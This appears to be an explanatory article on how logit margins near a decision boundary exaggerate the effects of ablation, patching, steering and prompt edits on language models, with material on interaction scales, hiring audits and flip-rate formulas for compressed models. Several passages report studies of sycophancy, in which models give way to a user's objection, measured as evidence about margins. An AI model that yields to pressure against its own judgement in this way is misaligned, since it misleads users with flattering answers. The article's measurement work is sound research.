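# How closeness to a decision boundary can exaggerate intervention and attribution effects in AI models

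## Decision boundaries, margins and interventions

To learn why an AI model gives a particular answer, researchers often intervene, for example by rewording the prompt, switching off part of the network or adding a signal to its internal state, and count how often the answer changes. That count depends on the inputs as well as the intervention. A weak disturbance is enough to change the answer when the model is nearly undecided between two options, but a much stronger one can fail when the model heavily favours one of them. The decision boundary is the set of inputs, or of internal states, at which the two leading answers tie. An experiment whose test inputs cluster near that boundary can make an intervention look more powerful than it is on other inputs.

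Researchers have no settled name for this problem. Much of the direct evidence comes from 2026 papers on separate subjects, such as sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in to its user) and the effect of irrelevant text in a prompt.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) treats this as classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a class and the model choosing one based on the text so far. The model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. In the book's example, logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10,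 0.74 and 0.01. The highest logit is 2.0 above the next highest, so its probability is *e*², or about 7.4, times as large.

With only two possible answers the formula becomes simpler. If their logits are *a* and *b*, and *m* = *a* − *b*, the probability of the first answer is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−m).

The output depends only on the difference between the logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the output unchanged, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Solving the formula for *m* gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, so *m* is measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1 nat to 73%, 2 nats to 88%, 3 nats to 95% and 5 nats to 99.3%.

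For a yes-or-no decision, the boundary is at p = 0.5, where *m* = 0. With more than two candidates, the formula gives the first answer's share of the two leading answers' combined probability. Those two answers can tie at any probability up to 50%, such as 30% each.

### Margin and signed margin

The margin of an input is the leading answer's logit minus the runner-up's, before any intervention. It is zero at the decision boundary and never negative. Kalita and Singh (2026) define the margin this way for image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

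That last property makes the plain margin awkward for recording the effect of an intervention. Suppose a model favours "yes" by 0.5 nats and, after a prompt edit, favours "no" by 0.5 nats. The plain margin is 0.5 both times, although the answer has changed. The signed margin fixes the two answers beforehand and always subtracts in the same order. Here, "yes" minus "no" goes from 0.5 to −0.5, a shift of one nat. The sign gives the preferred answer and the size gives the strength of the preference. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, use the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. Subtracting logits gives the same result, since the softmax divides both answers by the same total.

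When a question has more than two options, measuring a margin requires choosing which wrong answer to compare with the correct one. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, defines the margin as the correct answer's logit minus that of the strongest wrong answer. The wrong answer is chosen once per question, on the unmodified model, and kept for every intervention. Choosing it again each time would have put a kink in the margin wherever one wrong answer overtook another, and the study's analysis, which relies on derivatives, would have failed at those points. But when the wrong answer is fixed, a different one can overtake the correct answer while the margin stays positive, so counting flips still requires checking every option.

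"Margin" has other meanings in machine learning, including geometric distance from the boundary. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of French prompts, it means the gap between the two highest probabilities. This gap ranks inputs in the same order as the logit margin when there are only two answers, but it compresses differences between large margins. Logit margins of 5 and 10 nats correspond to gaps of 0.987 and 0.9999, which look almost identical even though the logit margin must shift twice as far to change the second input's answer.

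### Ways of intervening, and attribution

The simplest intervention is a prompt edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the common form, which they call counterfactual prompting. An experimenter changes one factor in the prompt, holds the rest constant and compares the outputs. For example, the experimenter might change a patient's gender in a medical question and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. Other prompt edits insert an irrelevant passage or add a line in which the user disputes the model's first answer.

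The remaining interventions act inside the network. For each input, every component of a model (such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer) produces numbers called activations, which feed into later components and finally into the logits. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and the result can depend on which is used. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed twelve selected neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, while it answered questions about capital cities, and the signed margin fell by 27%. When Yavuz instead replaced their activations with averages over other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depended on, with no evidence that it also removed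 information about a particular city.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart, and looks at the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so a change in the output suggests that the patched part of the network deals with which landmark it is.

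In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writes this as z + αv, where z is the original activations, v is the steering vector and α is the strength of the push. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that bring out a behaviour such as honesty, then subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite.

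An attribution method scores each input feature or component for its part in the output, often without intervening on the model. A gradient method, for instance, measures how steeply the output changes with an activation, then multiplies that slope by the size of the change being considered. It can score a very large number of components in a few passes through the network, whereas testing them directly usually takes a separate run for each one. But the slope is accurate only near the state where it was measured, so Zhang and colleagues describe gradient scores as local proxies that researchers typically check by intervening. In a second experiment, Yavuz ranked neurons by a gradient estimate and then intervened on the top 300 one at a time.

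### One push, two inputs

Experimenters commonly report the effect of an intervention in one of three ways. They may report the flip rate, which is the share of test inputs that flip, meaning that the model's chosen answer changes. They may instead report the change in an answer's probability, or the margin shift, which is the change in signed margin on each input. The three measures can disagree even on a single input. Yang and colleagues describe a model whose probability for "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. This drop does not count as a flip, though the signed margin changes by about 1.2 nats.

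An intervention might push two inputs towards the boundary by 1 nat each, where the first input has a margin of 0.5 and the second has a margin of 5.

| | Input near the boundary | Input far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Signed margin before | 0.5 | 5 |
| Signed margin after | −0.5 | 4 |
| Margin shift | −1 nat | −1 nat |
| Probability of the original answer before | 62% | 99.3% |
| Probability of the original answer after | 38% | 98.2% |
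| Change in probability | −24 points | −1.1 points |
| Chosen answer | flips | stays the same |

The intervention shifted both inputs' margins by the same amount, but it changed the first input's probability about twenty-two times as much as the second's, and a flip count records an effect only on the first. The probability changes differ because the curve 1 / (1 + e^−m) is nearly straight around zero and flattens towards both ends. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Only the first input flipped because the push was larger than its margin but smaller than the second's. If every input received this same push, the flip rate would be the share of inputs with margins below 1.

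One reason to treat the two pushes as equal in nats, rather than compare them in percentage points, is that a transformer, the standard design of language models, builds its output by adding up its components' contributions. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component can therefore easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but not a probability.

Real interventions are less tidy than the example. Wang and colleagues inserted an unrelated passage into questions about images and plotted each signed margin after the insertion against the margin before it. The points lay close to a straight line, but the shift was not the same for every input. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether objects appear in a picture, the new margin was roughly 0.55 times the old one, minus 1.05. On that line, an input that starts at 0.5 ends at about −0.8, and one that starts at 5 ends at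 1.7. Only the first input flips, although the second moves further, by 3.3 nats compared with 1.3. A flip count would therefore rank the two effects in the wrong order if the experimenter cares about the size of the margin shift.

### The question for a reported effect

Several experiments have found that answers flip more often at low margins. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* sorted the questions that each of six models had answered correctly into quarters by the gap between the two highest probabilities. Small edits to the French text turned correct answers into wrong ones most often in the lowest quarter, for all six models and at both strengths of edit. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), the margin before any edit was a good predictor of which rewrites would break a Qwen model's correct answers. Without any information about the rewrite itself, it achieved an area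 under the ROC curve of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that a user's mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger near a model's own boundary than on items where the model always gave the same answer.

The choice of inputs also affects the results of experiments inside the network. Yavuz gave three small models two-step riddles, including one about *The Lion King* with "Scar" as the right answer and "Simba" as the intermediate step. Patching twelve neurons with activations from the question about the intermediate step made the models prefer that step over the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. The four cases where this failed all had starting margins of at least 4.6 nats. Yavuz included only riddles with a margin of at least 1 nat. A higher minimum might have lowered the success rate even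 with the same neurons and patch, although the riddles differed in more than their margins and 32 cases is a small sample.

Margin can also confound comparisons between two groups of inputs, because a difference in margin can be mistaken for the effect under study. Even a single flip rate is hard to interpret by itself. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer on 14.9% of 919 medical questions, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The model may have been nearly undecided on many of the questions, or it may react strongly to any rewording, and the flip rates can't distinguish these explanations. A large measured effect may therefore be due partly to the inputs the experimenters chose, and not only to the intervention.

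## Deciding whether margin is a confound for the question asked

When margins are uneven, an experiment's result is sometimes sound but holds only for the mix of inputs in the test set. In other cases, the margins create a difference between two groups that is unrelated to the intervention. To tell which applies, an experimenter has to specify what the experiment compares and what quantity the question is about.

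### Comparing an input with itself

Suppose an experimenter runs a model on an input, then ablates a component and reruns the same input with everything else fixed. If the answer flips, the ablation caused the flip. The starting margin can't be a confound here, because a confound has to differ between the things compared. Both runs have the same starting margin, since they share an input and the margin is defined before the ablation.

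Margin is instead an effect modifier, a property of the input that changes how large the intervention's effect is. The average over a test set is then a genuine causal effect for that set, but a set with a different mix of margins would have a different average. Huang and Zhang express this as a weighted sum. They sort items into bins by how evenly the model's own repeated answers split, so that the overall effect is

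E[Δ] = Σ_b (n_b / N) Δ_b,

where Δ_b is the mean effect in bin *b* and n_b / N is the share of all N items in that bin. For Anthropic's sonnet-5, a user's contrary opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 91.7 percentage points on ten items near the boundary, and by 17.5 points on items where 21 repeated answers had all agreed. Over the whole bank of 240 items the effect was 25.5 points. A test set with half its items from each of those two bins would have given about 55 points for the same model and the same wording.

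Keeping everything else fixed is harder when the model samples its answers at random, because a nearly undecided model may change its answer just from being asked twice. Huang and Zhang therefore replayed each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the rate of changed answers in those replays. That rate reached 26% for haiku-4.5 in some arithmetic conditions. Without such a control, an experimenter would mistake flips caused by resampling for effects of the intervention, mostly at low margins.

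### Comparing effects between groups

Margin can confound comparisons of effects across tasks, demographic groups, models or datasets. For example, an intervention might push every input 1 nat towards the boundary. If 30% of the inputs in one dataset have margins below 1 nat, and 5% in another, the flip rates will be 30% and 5%. The intervention looks six times as strong on the first dataset, although it shifted the margins in both by the same amount. Using the same questions for two models does not solve the problem, since one model may have a margin of 6 nats on a question where the other has 0.2.

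*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews studies that test models for hiring bias by swapping the first name on a résumé, and notes that their findings conflict. The studies used different candidates, designs and outputs, so conflicting findings need not mean that the models differ in bias. Differences in how close the candidates were to rejection could also contribute to the conflict.

A difference in starting points may not explain a difference in effects, and researchers can test whether it does. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI use made people's choices more alike. If the control group's choices were near the ends of the response scale, added noise alone could have produced this convergence. The researchers found some evidence of this in tasks with two options. When those tasks were excluded, convergence had no significant correlation with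 distance from the ends of the scale.

### Comparing two components on the same inputs

Comparing two components of one model on the same inputs is safer, because the margins are the same for both. If each component pushes every input towards the boundary by a constant amount, the stronger one will flip at least as many answers. But the difference in flip rates can still be a poor measure of the difference in strength. Pushes of 1 and 2 nats have equal flip rates if no input has a margin between 1 and 2 nats, and very different ones if most inputs do.

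Even the ranking of components can be wrong when a component's push varies from input to input. Suppose component A pushes every input exactly 1 nat towards the boundary, while B's pushes are normally distributed with a mean of 1 nat and a standard deviation of 3. On inputs with a margin of 0.5, A flips every answer and B flips 57%. On inputs with a margin of 2, A flips none and B flips 37%. The ranking reverses even though both components have the same average push on both sets of inputs. The comparison is also unfair if the experimenter picked the inputs because they responded to one of the two components.

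### Answers, preferences and mechanisms

An experimenter may want to know how many answers an intervention would change in deployment, how much it shifts the model's preference, or what part a component plays in the computation. Margin matters differently for each of these questions.

For questions about deployment, the flip rate is a strong candidate for the right measure, because users see the changed answer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen language models by having each act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen. The candidates came in pairs that differed only in name. A name that moves the margin by 0.3 nats makes no practical difference to a candidate whose margin is 6 nats, but it can decide the outcome for a borderline one. Such a test should include borderline candidates in the proportion in which they actually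 apply, and removing them would understate the harm.

The flip rate doesn't measure how strong the intervention's effect was, and it doesn't generalize to a population with different margins. It also misses changes in margin that don't cross the boundary. An intervention that lowers a margin from 5 nats to 0.2 flips nothing, but even a small further disturbance could then change the answer.

Margin shifts do record that movement, and they are closer to the computation because the components' contributions add up in the logits. But you can't tell from a margin shift alone whether any user would see a different answer. The average shift can be zero while many answers flip, if the intervention raises the margin by 3 nats on some inputs and lowers it by 3 on as many others. Margin shifts are also harder to compare between models, because they depend on the scale of the logits. If one model's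 logits were all exactly twice another's, the two would always choose the same answers and have the same flip rate, but the first model's margin shifts would be twice as large.

Neither measure is enough to support a claim about mechanism. When Yavuz zeroed twelve neurons, the margin did shift, but the shift was poor evidence that the neurons carried information about particular cities, and any other outcome measure would have had the same problem.

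### When an interaction depends on the scale

The choice of target also affects whether two groups seem to differ. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The 1-nat push on two inputs in the earlier table interacts with margin on the probability scale, but not in nats. Conversely, effects that are equal in percentage points can be unequal in nats. Raising a probability from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 nats, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes 2.5.

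Psychologists met this problem long before language models. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that a larger drop in the probability of a correct response need not mean faster forgetting. He imagined a memory experiment in which this probability fell between 5 and 20 seconds, and fell further under one condition than under another. He then drew four curves that might relate the quality of the stored information to the probability of a correct response. With two of the curves, forgetting was faster under the condition with the larger drop. With the third, it was equally fast under both conditions, and with the fourth, it was slower under the condition with the larger drop. The data alone could not determine which curve was right.

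Only a crossover interaction, where the order of the conditions reverses, survives every rescaling that preserves order. If an intervention raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 60% on one input and lowers it from 80% to 70% on another, no such rescaling can turn the fall into a rise. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call all other interactions removable. They give the example of a 100 km drive, where going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Their survey found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus raised it.

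Averaging weakens even the guarantee for crossovers, because the average probability can't be computed from the average margin alone. Suppose two inputs have signed margins of 0 and 6, and an intervention raises the first by 1 nat and lowers the second by 3. The average margin falls by 1 nat, but the average probability rises by about 9 points. The reported direction of an effect can therefore depend on which average the experimenter uses.

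Loftus allowed an exception when researchers know the exact curve, since they can convert their data and analyse the quantity they care about. Researchers with a model's logits can convert probabilities to margins this way, but they don't know the curve that relates margin to mechanism. Anyone who treats the margin as a measure of how much evidence the model has found for an answer is assuming that the two are linearly related, and has to defend that assumption separately.

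#### Interactions in logistic regression

The same problem arises in logistic regression, a common way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes. The method models the log-odds of "yes" as a sum of terms. To test whether an intervention works differently in two groups, researchers usually include a product term, the intervention variable multiplied by the group variable, and check whether its coefficient differs from zero. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that this coefficient is not the interaction in probability and can even have the opposite sign. A follow-up by Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, gives the formulas. For two continuous variables with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and no product term at all, the interaction in probability is

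β₁ β₂ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is generally not zero. If one variable is the starting signed margin and the other is the strength of a push towards "yes", the expression is negative whenever "yes" is already the likelier answer. The push then adds less probability the higher the margin, even though it adds the same number of nats.

Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010), in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, concluded that a significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful interaction in probability. Rainey (2015), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, objected to leaving the term out. When researchers wrongly expect the flattening of the curve alone to produce an interaction, omitting the term biases their results towards finding one, sometimes heavily. Including it removed most of that bias in Rainey's simulations. The two positions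 are largely compatible, since a researcher can include the product term and still calculate the interaction in probability.

Which of the two numbers to report depends on the question. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) separates "mechanical" interactions, which come from the shape of the curve, from "conceptual" ones, in which one variable changes the influence of another. In one example, the product term has a coefficient of +0.25, yet the effect of one variable on the probability falls by 8 points as the other rises from 1 to 2. Another example is a school that texts parents when a student misses homework. If the question is whether the student will get an A, the ceiling on high achievers' grades is part of the answer. If grades only stand in for how involved the student is, the coefficient is the better guide. By the same reasoning, someone forecasting changed answers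 should keep the part of the effect that comes from margin, and someone studying the push should separate it out.

However, the coefficient can still depend on margin. Suppose a model samples its answers, and an intervention pushes it 1 nat towards "yes" on two datasets. Every signed margin is 0 in the first dataset, while half are −4 and half are 4 in the second. Both start with 50% "yes" answers. The push raises this to 73% in the first and 52% in the second, so a regression that ignores margin estimates effects of 1 nat and 0.08 nats. Its product term would make the push look far weaker in the second dataset, although only the spread of margins differed.

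### The precedent of hiring audits

Economists long debated a closely related problem. To test employers for discrimination, researchers send out fictitious applications with equal qualifications but names that suggest different races, then compare how many lead to an interview. In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that such a study can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even if employers consider both groups equally productive on average.

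The objection rests on the fact that hiring is a threshold decision. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* explains it with a simple model, in which an employer adds up the qualifications on the application and an unobserved part of the applicant's productivity, and offers an interview if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the unobserved part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one. When the researcher gives everyone weak qualifications, only applicants with an unusually high unobserved part exceed the threshold, which favours the group that varies more. When the qualifications are strong, only applicants with an unusually low unobserved part fall below it, which favours the other group.

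The table shows this for normal distributions with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, and no discrimination. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, used the same variances (2.25 and 1) to illustrate the objection.

| Qualifications relative to the threshold | Interview rate, wider spread | Interview rate, narrower spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below | 25% | 16% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
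| 1 unit above | 75% | 84% |

A study with weak applications would report a 9-point bias against one group, and one with strong applications would report the same bias against the other. Heckman complained that audits rarely reported how well qualified their applicants were. The two components in the earlier example produced a reversal for the same reason, except that the spread that mattered was in the pushes rather than in unobserved productivity.

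Neumark's 2012 correction requires a study to include applications of varying quality. When a group's unobserved characteristics vary widely, one extra qualification changes fewer decisions. Researchers can therefore estimate the two groups' relative spread from how strongly qualifications affect each group's interview rate, and use it to separate discrimination from the effect of spread. The method assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups and that the unobserved characteristics follow a distribution of a particular shape.

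Neumark applied it to 4,784 applications from a well-known study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The usual analysis put the callback rate for applicants with Black-sounding names about 3 percentage points below the white rate of 9.65%. The corrected analysis put the part due to employers valuing these applicants less at 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the sample and controls. A difference in spread had hidden some of this effect, though the estimates were imprecise and the difference was not statistically significant. The correction can also weaken a finding. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to ten studies that had enough information. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

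Neumark argues that the corrected figure is the one that applies to real employers, because the effect of spread depends on the narrow range of qualifications the researcher chose. Much the same argument supports reporting margin shifts alongside flip rates. Experimenters who can read an AI model's logits can measure the distance to the threshold, which economists have to infer. Auditors who see only a one-word answer have to infer it too. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one preregistered audit of AI decisions in hiring, lending and triage found that ties and preferences for a certain order of options rivalled the demographic effects under study. That would be unsurprising if the models' margins between many of the options were small.

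### Adjusting away the effect under study

When margin may be a confound, experimenters can stratify or reweight the inputs to compare groups at equal margins. But if the property under study works by changing the starting margin, holding the margin fixed removes part of the effect they wanted to measure, which statisticians call over-adjustment.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a signed margin of 2 nats for a candidate with one name and 1 nat for the same résumé with another. The change of name lowered the second candidate's margin by 1 nat. If the experimenter matches candidates on margins measured with the names in place, the second candidate will be matched with a less qualified person who has the favoured name and also a margin of 1 nat. The model treats these two alike, so the discrimination disappears from the results. Measuring the margin on the résumé without a name avoids this. Adjusting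 for margin would be appropriate if one group's résumés happened to be weaker, because the difference in margin would then come from sampling and not from the names.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's typical margin from 3 nats to 1, and a user's objection pushes either version by 2 nats. The objection flips the retrained model's typical answers but not the original's. Retraining has made the model easier to sway, even though the objection pushes no harder than before. At equal margins the two models respond identically, so an experimenter who reports only that comparison may appear to have shown that retraining did not make the model easier to sway.

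Direct evidence of over-adjustment in language models is scarce, but an experiment by Huang and Zhang comes close. They planted an answer in the conversation as though the model had given it, either as a bare verdict or with a rationale of varying length. The planted text made the model less likely to change its answer when nobody objected. When the planted answer was one the model itself rarely gave, a bare verdict cut the rate of change to 0.53 of what independent fresh answers would produce, and a rationale cut it to between 0.37 and 0.40. The rate of change under an objection varied little with the length of the text, so the difference between the two rates grew with length almost entirely because the rate without an objection fell. Longer rationales mainly affected how firmly the model kept its answer before any objection, but the difference alone could suggest that they made the model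 easier to pressure. Huang and Zhang did not hold margins fixed in this comparison, so it shows that a property can act through the baseline, but not how much of its effect an adjustment for margin would remove.

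## Calculating the effect that margin alone would produce

Suppose that ablating a component flips 5% of a model's answers. Almost any disturbance to the logits would flip some answers, so the 5% means little without an estimate of how many flips to expect from a disturbance of that size. Calculating that estimate involves finding the condition under which a single answer flips, then using the margin distribution to find the fraction of inputs that meet it.

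### The flip inequality

Let the leading answer *a* have logit z_a and margin *m*, so that every other answer's logit is at most z_a − m. An intervention changes the leader's logit by Δ_a and the logit of some competitor *b* by Δ_b. The answer can flip to *b* only if the competitor's new logit is at least as high as the leader's:

z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a.

Rearranging gives

Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_b ≥ m.

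For the decision to flip, the competitor has to gain on the leader by at least the margin. It gains most when its own logit rises and the leader's falls, so the gain can't exceed |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|, the combined size of the two changes.

Kalita and Singh take this one step further. They compare the combined change with the length of the whole logit change, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all answers. For any two numbers, (x + y)² ≤ 2(x² + y²), because the right side minus the left is (x − y)². A flip therefore requires

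m ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

No constant smaller than √2 would work. If the leader falls by 1 nat and the competitor rises by 1 nat while nothing else moves, the combined change is 2 nats and ‖Δ‖ is √2, so the two sides are equal.

The inequality is necessary for a flip but not sufficient. Adding 1 to each of 32,000 logits produces a change of length 179 but does not change the answer. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Leaving ties aside, the answer changes if and only if some other logit rises relative to the top logit by more than the original gap between them. That logit need not be the second-highest. With logits of 5, 4.5 and 3, raising only the last by 2.5 changes the answer.

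The inequality includes both the margin and the logit change, but in practice one of them may largely determine whether the token changes. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats. The model always chose its top token, yet 59 of the outputs differed between the formats. The rounding error accumulated inside the network was about as large where the token changed as where it didn't, but the margins were much smaller where it changed. In 30 of the 59 cases the two leading tokens were exactly tied, while the median margin at matched steps in the agreeing outputs was about 5.9.

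The inequality also implies that an input whose margin exceeds √2 ‖Δ‖ can't flip. Kalita and Singh, who mainly study whether perturbation tests add anything to the margin, used this to build a guarantee. They applied six mild edits to each image in a calibration set, recorded the largest value of √2 ‖Δ‖ for each image, and set a threshold at a high quantile of these values. For a new image from the same population, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and an edit still flips it is at most a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. The guarantee held in all 84 runs.

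### From margins to a flip rate

For a whole test set, the effect of margin alone depends on the density of margins at zero, ρ(0), which is the share of inputs per nat of margin just above the boundary. If ρ(0) is 0.10 per nat, about 1% of inputs have margins below 0.1 nats and about 2% have margins below 0.2 nats.

An input flips when the push towards the boundary is larger than its margin. If pushes don't depend on margins, the flip rate is

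∫ ρ(m) · P(push > m) dm,

where the integral runs over all margins from zero upwards and a push away from the boundary counts as zero. If the pushes are small, only margins near zero contribute, and ρ(m) is close to ρ(0) there. The density can then come outside the integral. What remains, ∫ P(push > m) dm, is the average push towards the boundary.

When the shifts are symmetric in sign, as many inputs move away from the boundary as towards it, and by the same amounts. The average push towards the boundary is then half the mean absolute margin shift, so

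flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (mean absolute margin shift) / 2.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives and tests this formula. With a density of 0.10 per nat and a mean absolute shift of 0.2 nats, it gives 0.10 × 0.2 / 2 = 1%. If every shift is towards the boundary, there is no division by two and the result is 2%. The formula uses the absolute shift so that opposite shifts don't cancel.

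The next table keeps the mean absolute shift at 0.2 nats and changes only the test set.

| Density of margins at zero | Flip rate, symmetric pushes | Flip rate, all pushes towards the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per nat | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.10 per nat | 1% | 2% |
| 0.20 per nat | 2% | 4% |
| 1.00 per nat | 10% | 20% |

Doubling the density doubles the flip rate, even though the intervention is the same. If 10% of a test set has margins below 1 nat and the experimenter keeps only those inputs, this selection raises the density from 0.10 to 1.00, and the intervention seems ten times as strong. A minimum margin has the opposite effect. Yavuz's riddles all had margins of at least 1 nat, so their density at zero was zero and only pushes of 1 nat or more could flip an answer.

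#### When the assumptions fail

Random disturbances plausibly have symmetric effects, but a user who objects to an answer pushes against that answer. In that case, the experimenter should use the average push towards the boundary instead of half the mean absolute shift.

Shifts can also depend on the starting margin, as they did when Wang and colleagues inserted unrelated passages. Small pushes can flip only inputs already close to the boundary, so the mean shift should come from those inputs. Felicio averages over positions with margins below 1 nat.

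For pushes of several nats, the density at zero is not enough, because larger margins matter too. The experimenter can instead pair each input's margin with the shift measured on a randomly chosen other input, and count how often the push towards the boundary exceeds the margin. This version works even when shifts are large or asymmetric, but it still assumes that they are independent of margins. Neither version counts flips to answers other than the runner-up.

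#### Comparing the prediction with a result

Suppose an intervention has a mean absolute shift of 0.2 nats on two datasets, whose densities are 0.10 and 0.20 per nat. The formula gives flip rates of 1% and 2%, so observing those rates would not be evidence that the intervention works differently on the two datasets. A flip rate of 5% on the second would need another explanation, since only 4% would flip even if every shift were towards the boundary. The shifts might be larger than average near the boundary, or a third answer might often overtake the leading one.

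When the predicted flip rate matches the observed one, the flip rate adds no information beyond the size of the shifts and the density of the margins. The intervention still shifted the margins by 0.2 nats on average.

### A test on compressed models

The most extensive test of the formula comes from model compression. Engineers shrink language models by storing their weights in fewer bits (quantization) or by deleting some of them (pruning). They usually check the result by comparing accuracy before and after. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, even though up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

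Compression changed a model's answers more often when its two best options had similar probabilities. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave on a general-knowledge test, but only 5.0% of the right ones. The average gap between the two highest probabilities was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones, so a disturbance of equal size would also have changed more of the wrong answers. The difference in rates therefore doesn't by itself show that compression does more damage to the questions a model finds hard.

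Felicio then predicted the number of flips, which are positions where an altered copy of a model has a different top token from the original. The study covers 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and 802 altered copies of them. Most of the copies came from quantization or pruning, and others from removing whole layers or adding random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original over the same texts, giving both the same preceding tokens at every position so that an early disagreement couldn't cause later ones.

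The formula predicted flips well without any fitted constants. Felicio tested it on 42 combinations of a model and a collection of text. The median ratio of observed to predicted flips for each collection ranged from 0.93 (natural Wikipedia text) to 1.09 (maths problems). The shifts were close to symmetric, with a median of 50.4% of nearly undecided positions moving towards the boundary. The density in the worked example is realistic, since Felicio estimated 0.097 per nat for the model Gemma-3-4B.

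Part of this accuracy comes from two errors that offset each other. The formula counts only flips in which the runner-up overtakes the leader. These made up a median of 87% of flips under mild and moderate compression, and in the rest a third token took the lead. The totals matched anyway, so the runner-up must have overtaken the leader somewhat less often than predicted. This is expected if margins become rarer farther from zero, as they did in every combination. The formula therefore predicts how many answers flip better than it predicts which ones flip.

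It is less clear whether the result extends to the interventions used to study models. The division by two was justified because most compression methods moved margins in much the same way as random noise. Removing layers, the method most like an ablation, fit this pattern worst. It moved margins about 8% less than random noise with the same overall effect on the probabilities, though this estimate comes from only three combinations of model and text. Felicio did not test steering or changes to the prompt.

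#### Total variation and KL divergence

Reports on compressed models often give a single number for how far the probabilities moved, such as total variation or KL divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of old to new probability, weighted by the old probabilities. Felicio averaged both over the positions in a text and compared them with the flip rate.

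The flip rate was close to total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. The flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, because a logit change of size ε shifts the margin in proportion to ε but raises the divergence in proportion to ε². The ratio of the flip rate to this square root varied about fourfold across models and texts.

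Most of that variation arises from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. Two texts can have the same average divergence, say 0.01, but different average roots. If every token in the first text has a divergence of 0.01, its average root is 0.1. If one token in a hundred in the second text has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, its average root is 0.01. If flips are proportional to the root at each token, the second text has a tenth as many flips. Felicio's maths problems were more like the second text, because the models were almost certain of most tokens and a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence.

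KL divergence is unreliable for comparing results from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. For copies of one model on one text, both measures almost always ranked the pair correctly.

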